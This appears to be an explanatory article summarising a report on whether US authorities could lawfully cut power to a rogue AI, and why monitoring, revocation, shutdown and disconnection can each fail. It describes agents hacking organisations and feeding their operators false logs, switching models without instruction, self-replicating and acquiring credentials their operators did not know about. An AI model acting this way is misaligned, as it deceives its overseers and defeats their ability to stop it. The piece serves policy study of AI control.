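*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, concludes that at present neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully switch off the electricity to a rogue AI quickly. People tend to assume that the authorities could do this if every other control failed.

A power cut comes last in one proposed sequence of six responses, after monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. It is last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and it would also stop everything else in the building.

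Each response can fail. The developer can't shut down copies that run on other people's machines, and a data centre's operator may refuse to act or be impossible to reach. If even one network connection is missed, the system stays online. Cutting grid power may not shut the system down either, because data centres have backup supplies. In two recent events, these kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

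Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted copy, and the firm does not know there is anything to stop. A court could order the data centre to act, but this would take time.

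A company usually keeps control of a closed model, but if it licenses the weights for private use, as in this case, it may have little more power over the resulting agent than the developer of an open model has. Running a model also takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those where companies train leading models.

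Most of the agents described so far would never require anything so drastic. A host could close one customer's account, and an operator could turn off a laptop. The report also limits its argument to agents that cannot quickly start again elsewhere. Cutting power to a single building would not stop an agent that could, just as any other attempt to remove it would fail if it copied itself faster than it was removed.

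### Whether revocation still works

Withdrawing the model is arguably becoming a weaker remedy, since operators can switch within minutes to open models that are nearly as good and that no developer can recall. Agents may even make the switch themselves. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that a security lab saw agents change their underlying model without a person telling them to. In October 2026, Anthropic also warned about models capable of replicating themselves.

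The usual reply is that an agent also needs a machine, accounts and money, which hosts, platforms and payment services can still cut off.

The evidence so far supports this reply, at least for agents that do harm by communicating. Truth Terminal reached its buyers through X, the AI Village's agents sent their unwanted messages through Google accounts, and MJ Rathbun approached its target through GitHub. Switching to another model would not have given any of these agents a new audience. X, Google or GitHub could have stopped most of the trouble without knowing which model the agent used.

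But an operator can open new accounts, and a platform suspends one only if it receives a complaint and somebody there acts on it, usually after the message has gone out.

The reply is weakest for agents that break into computers or use other people's accounts. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have already acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about. A platform can suspend an account it knows an agent is using, but if the agent has stolen the account, the platform first has to distinguish the agent's activity from the rightful owner's.
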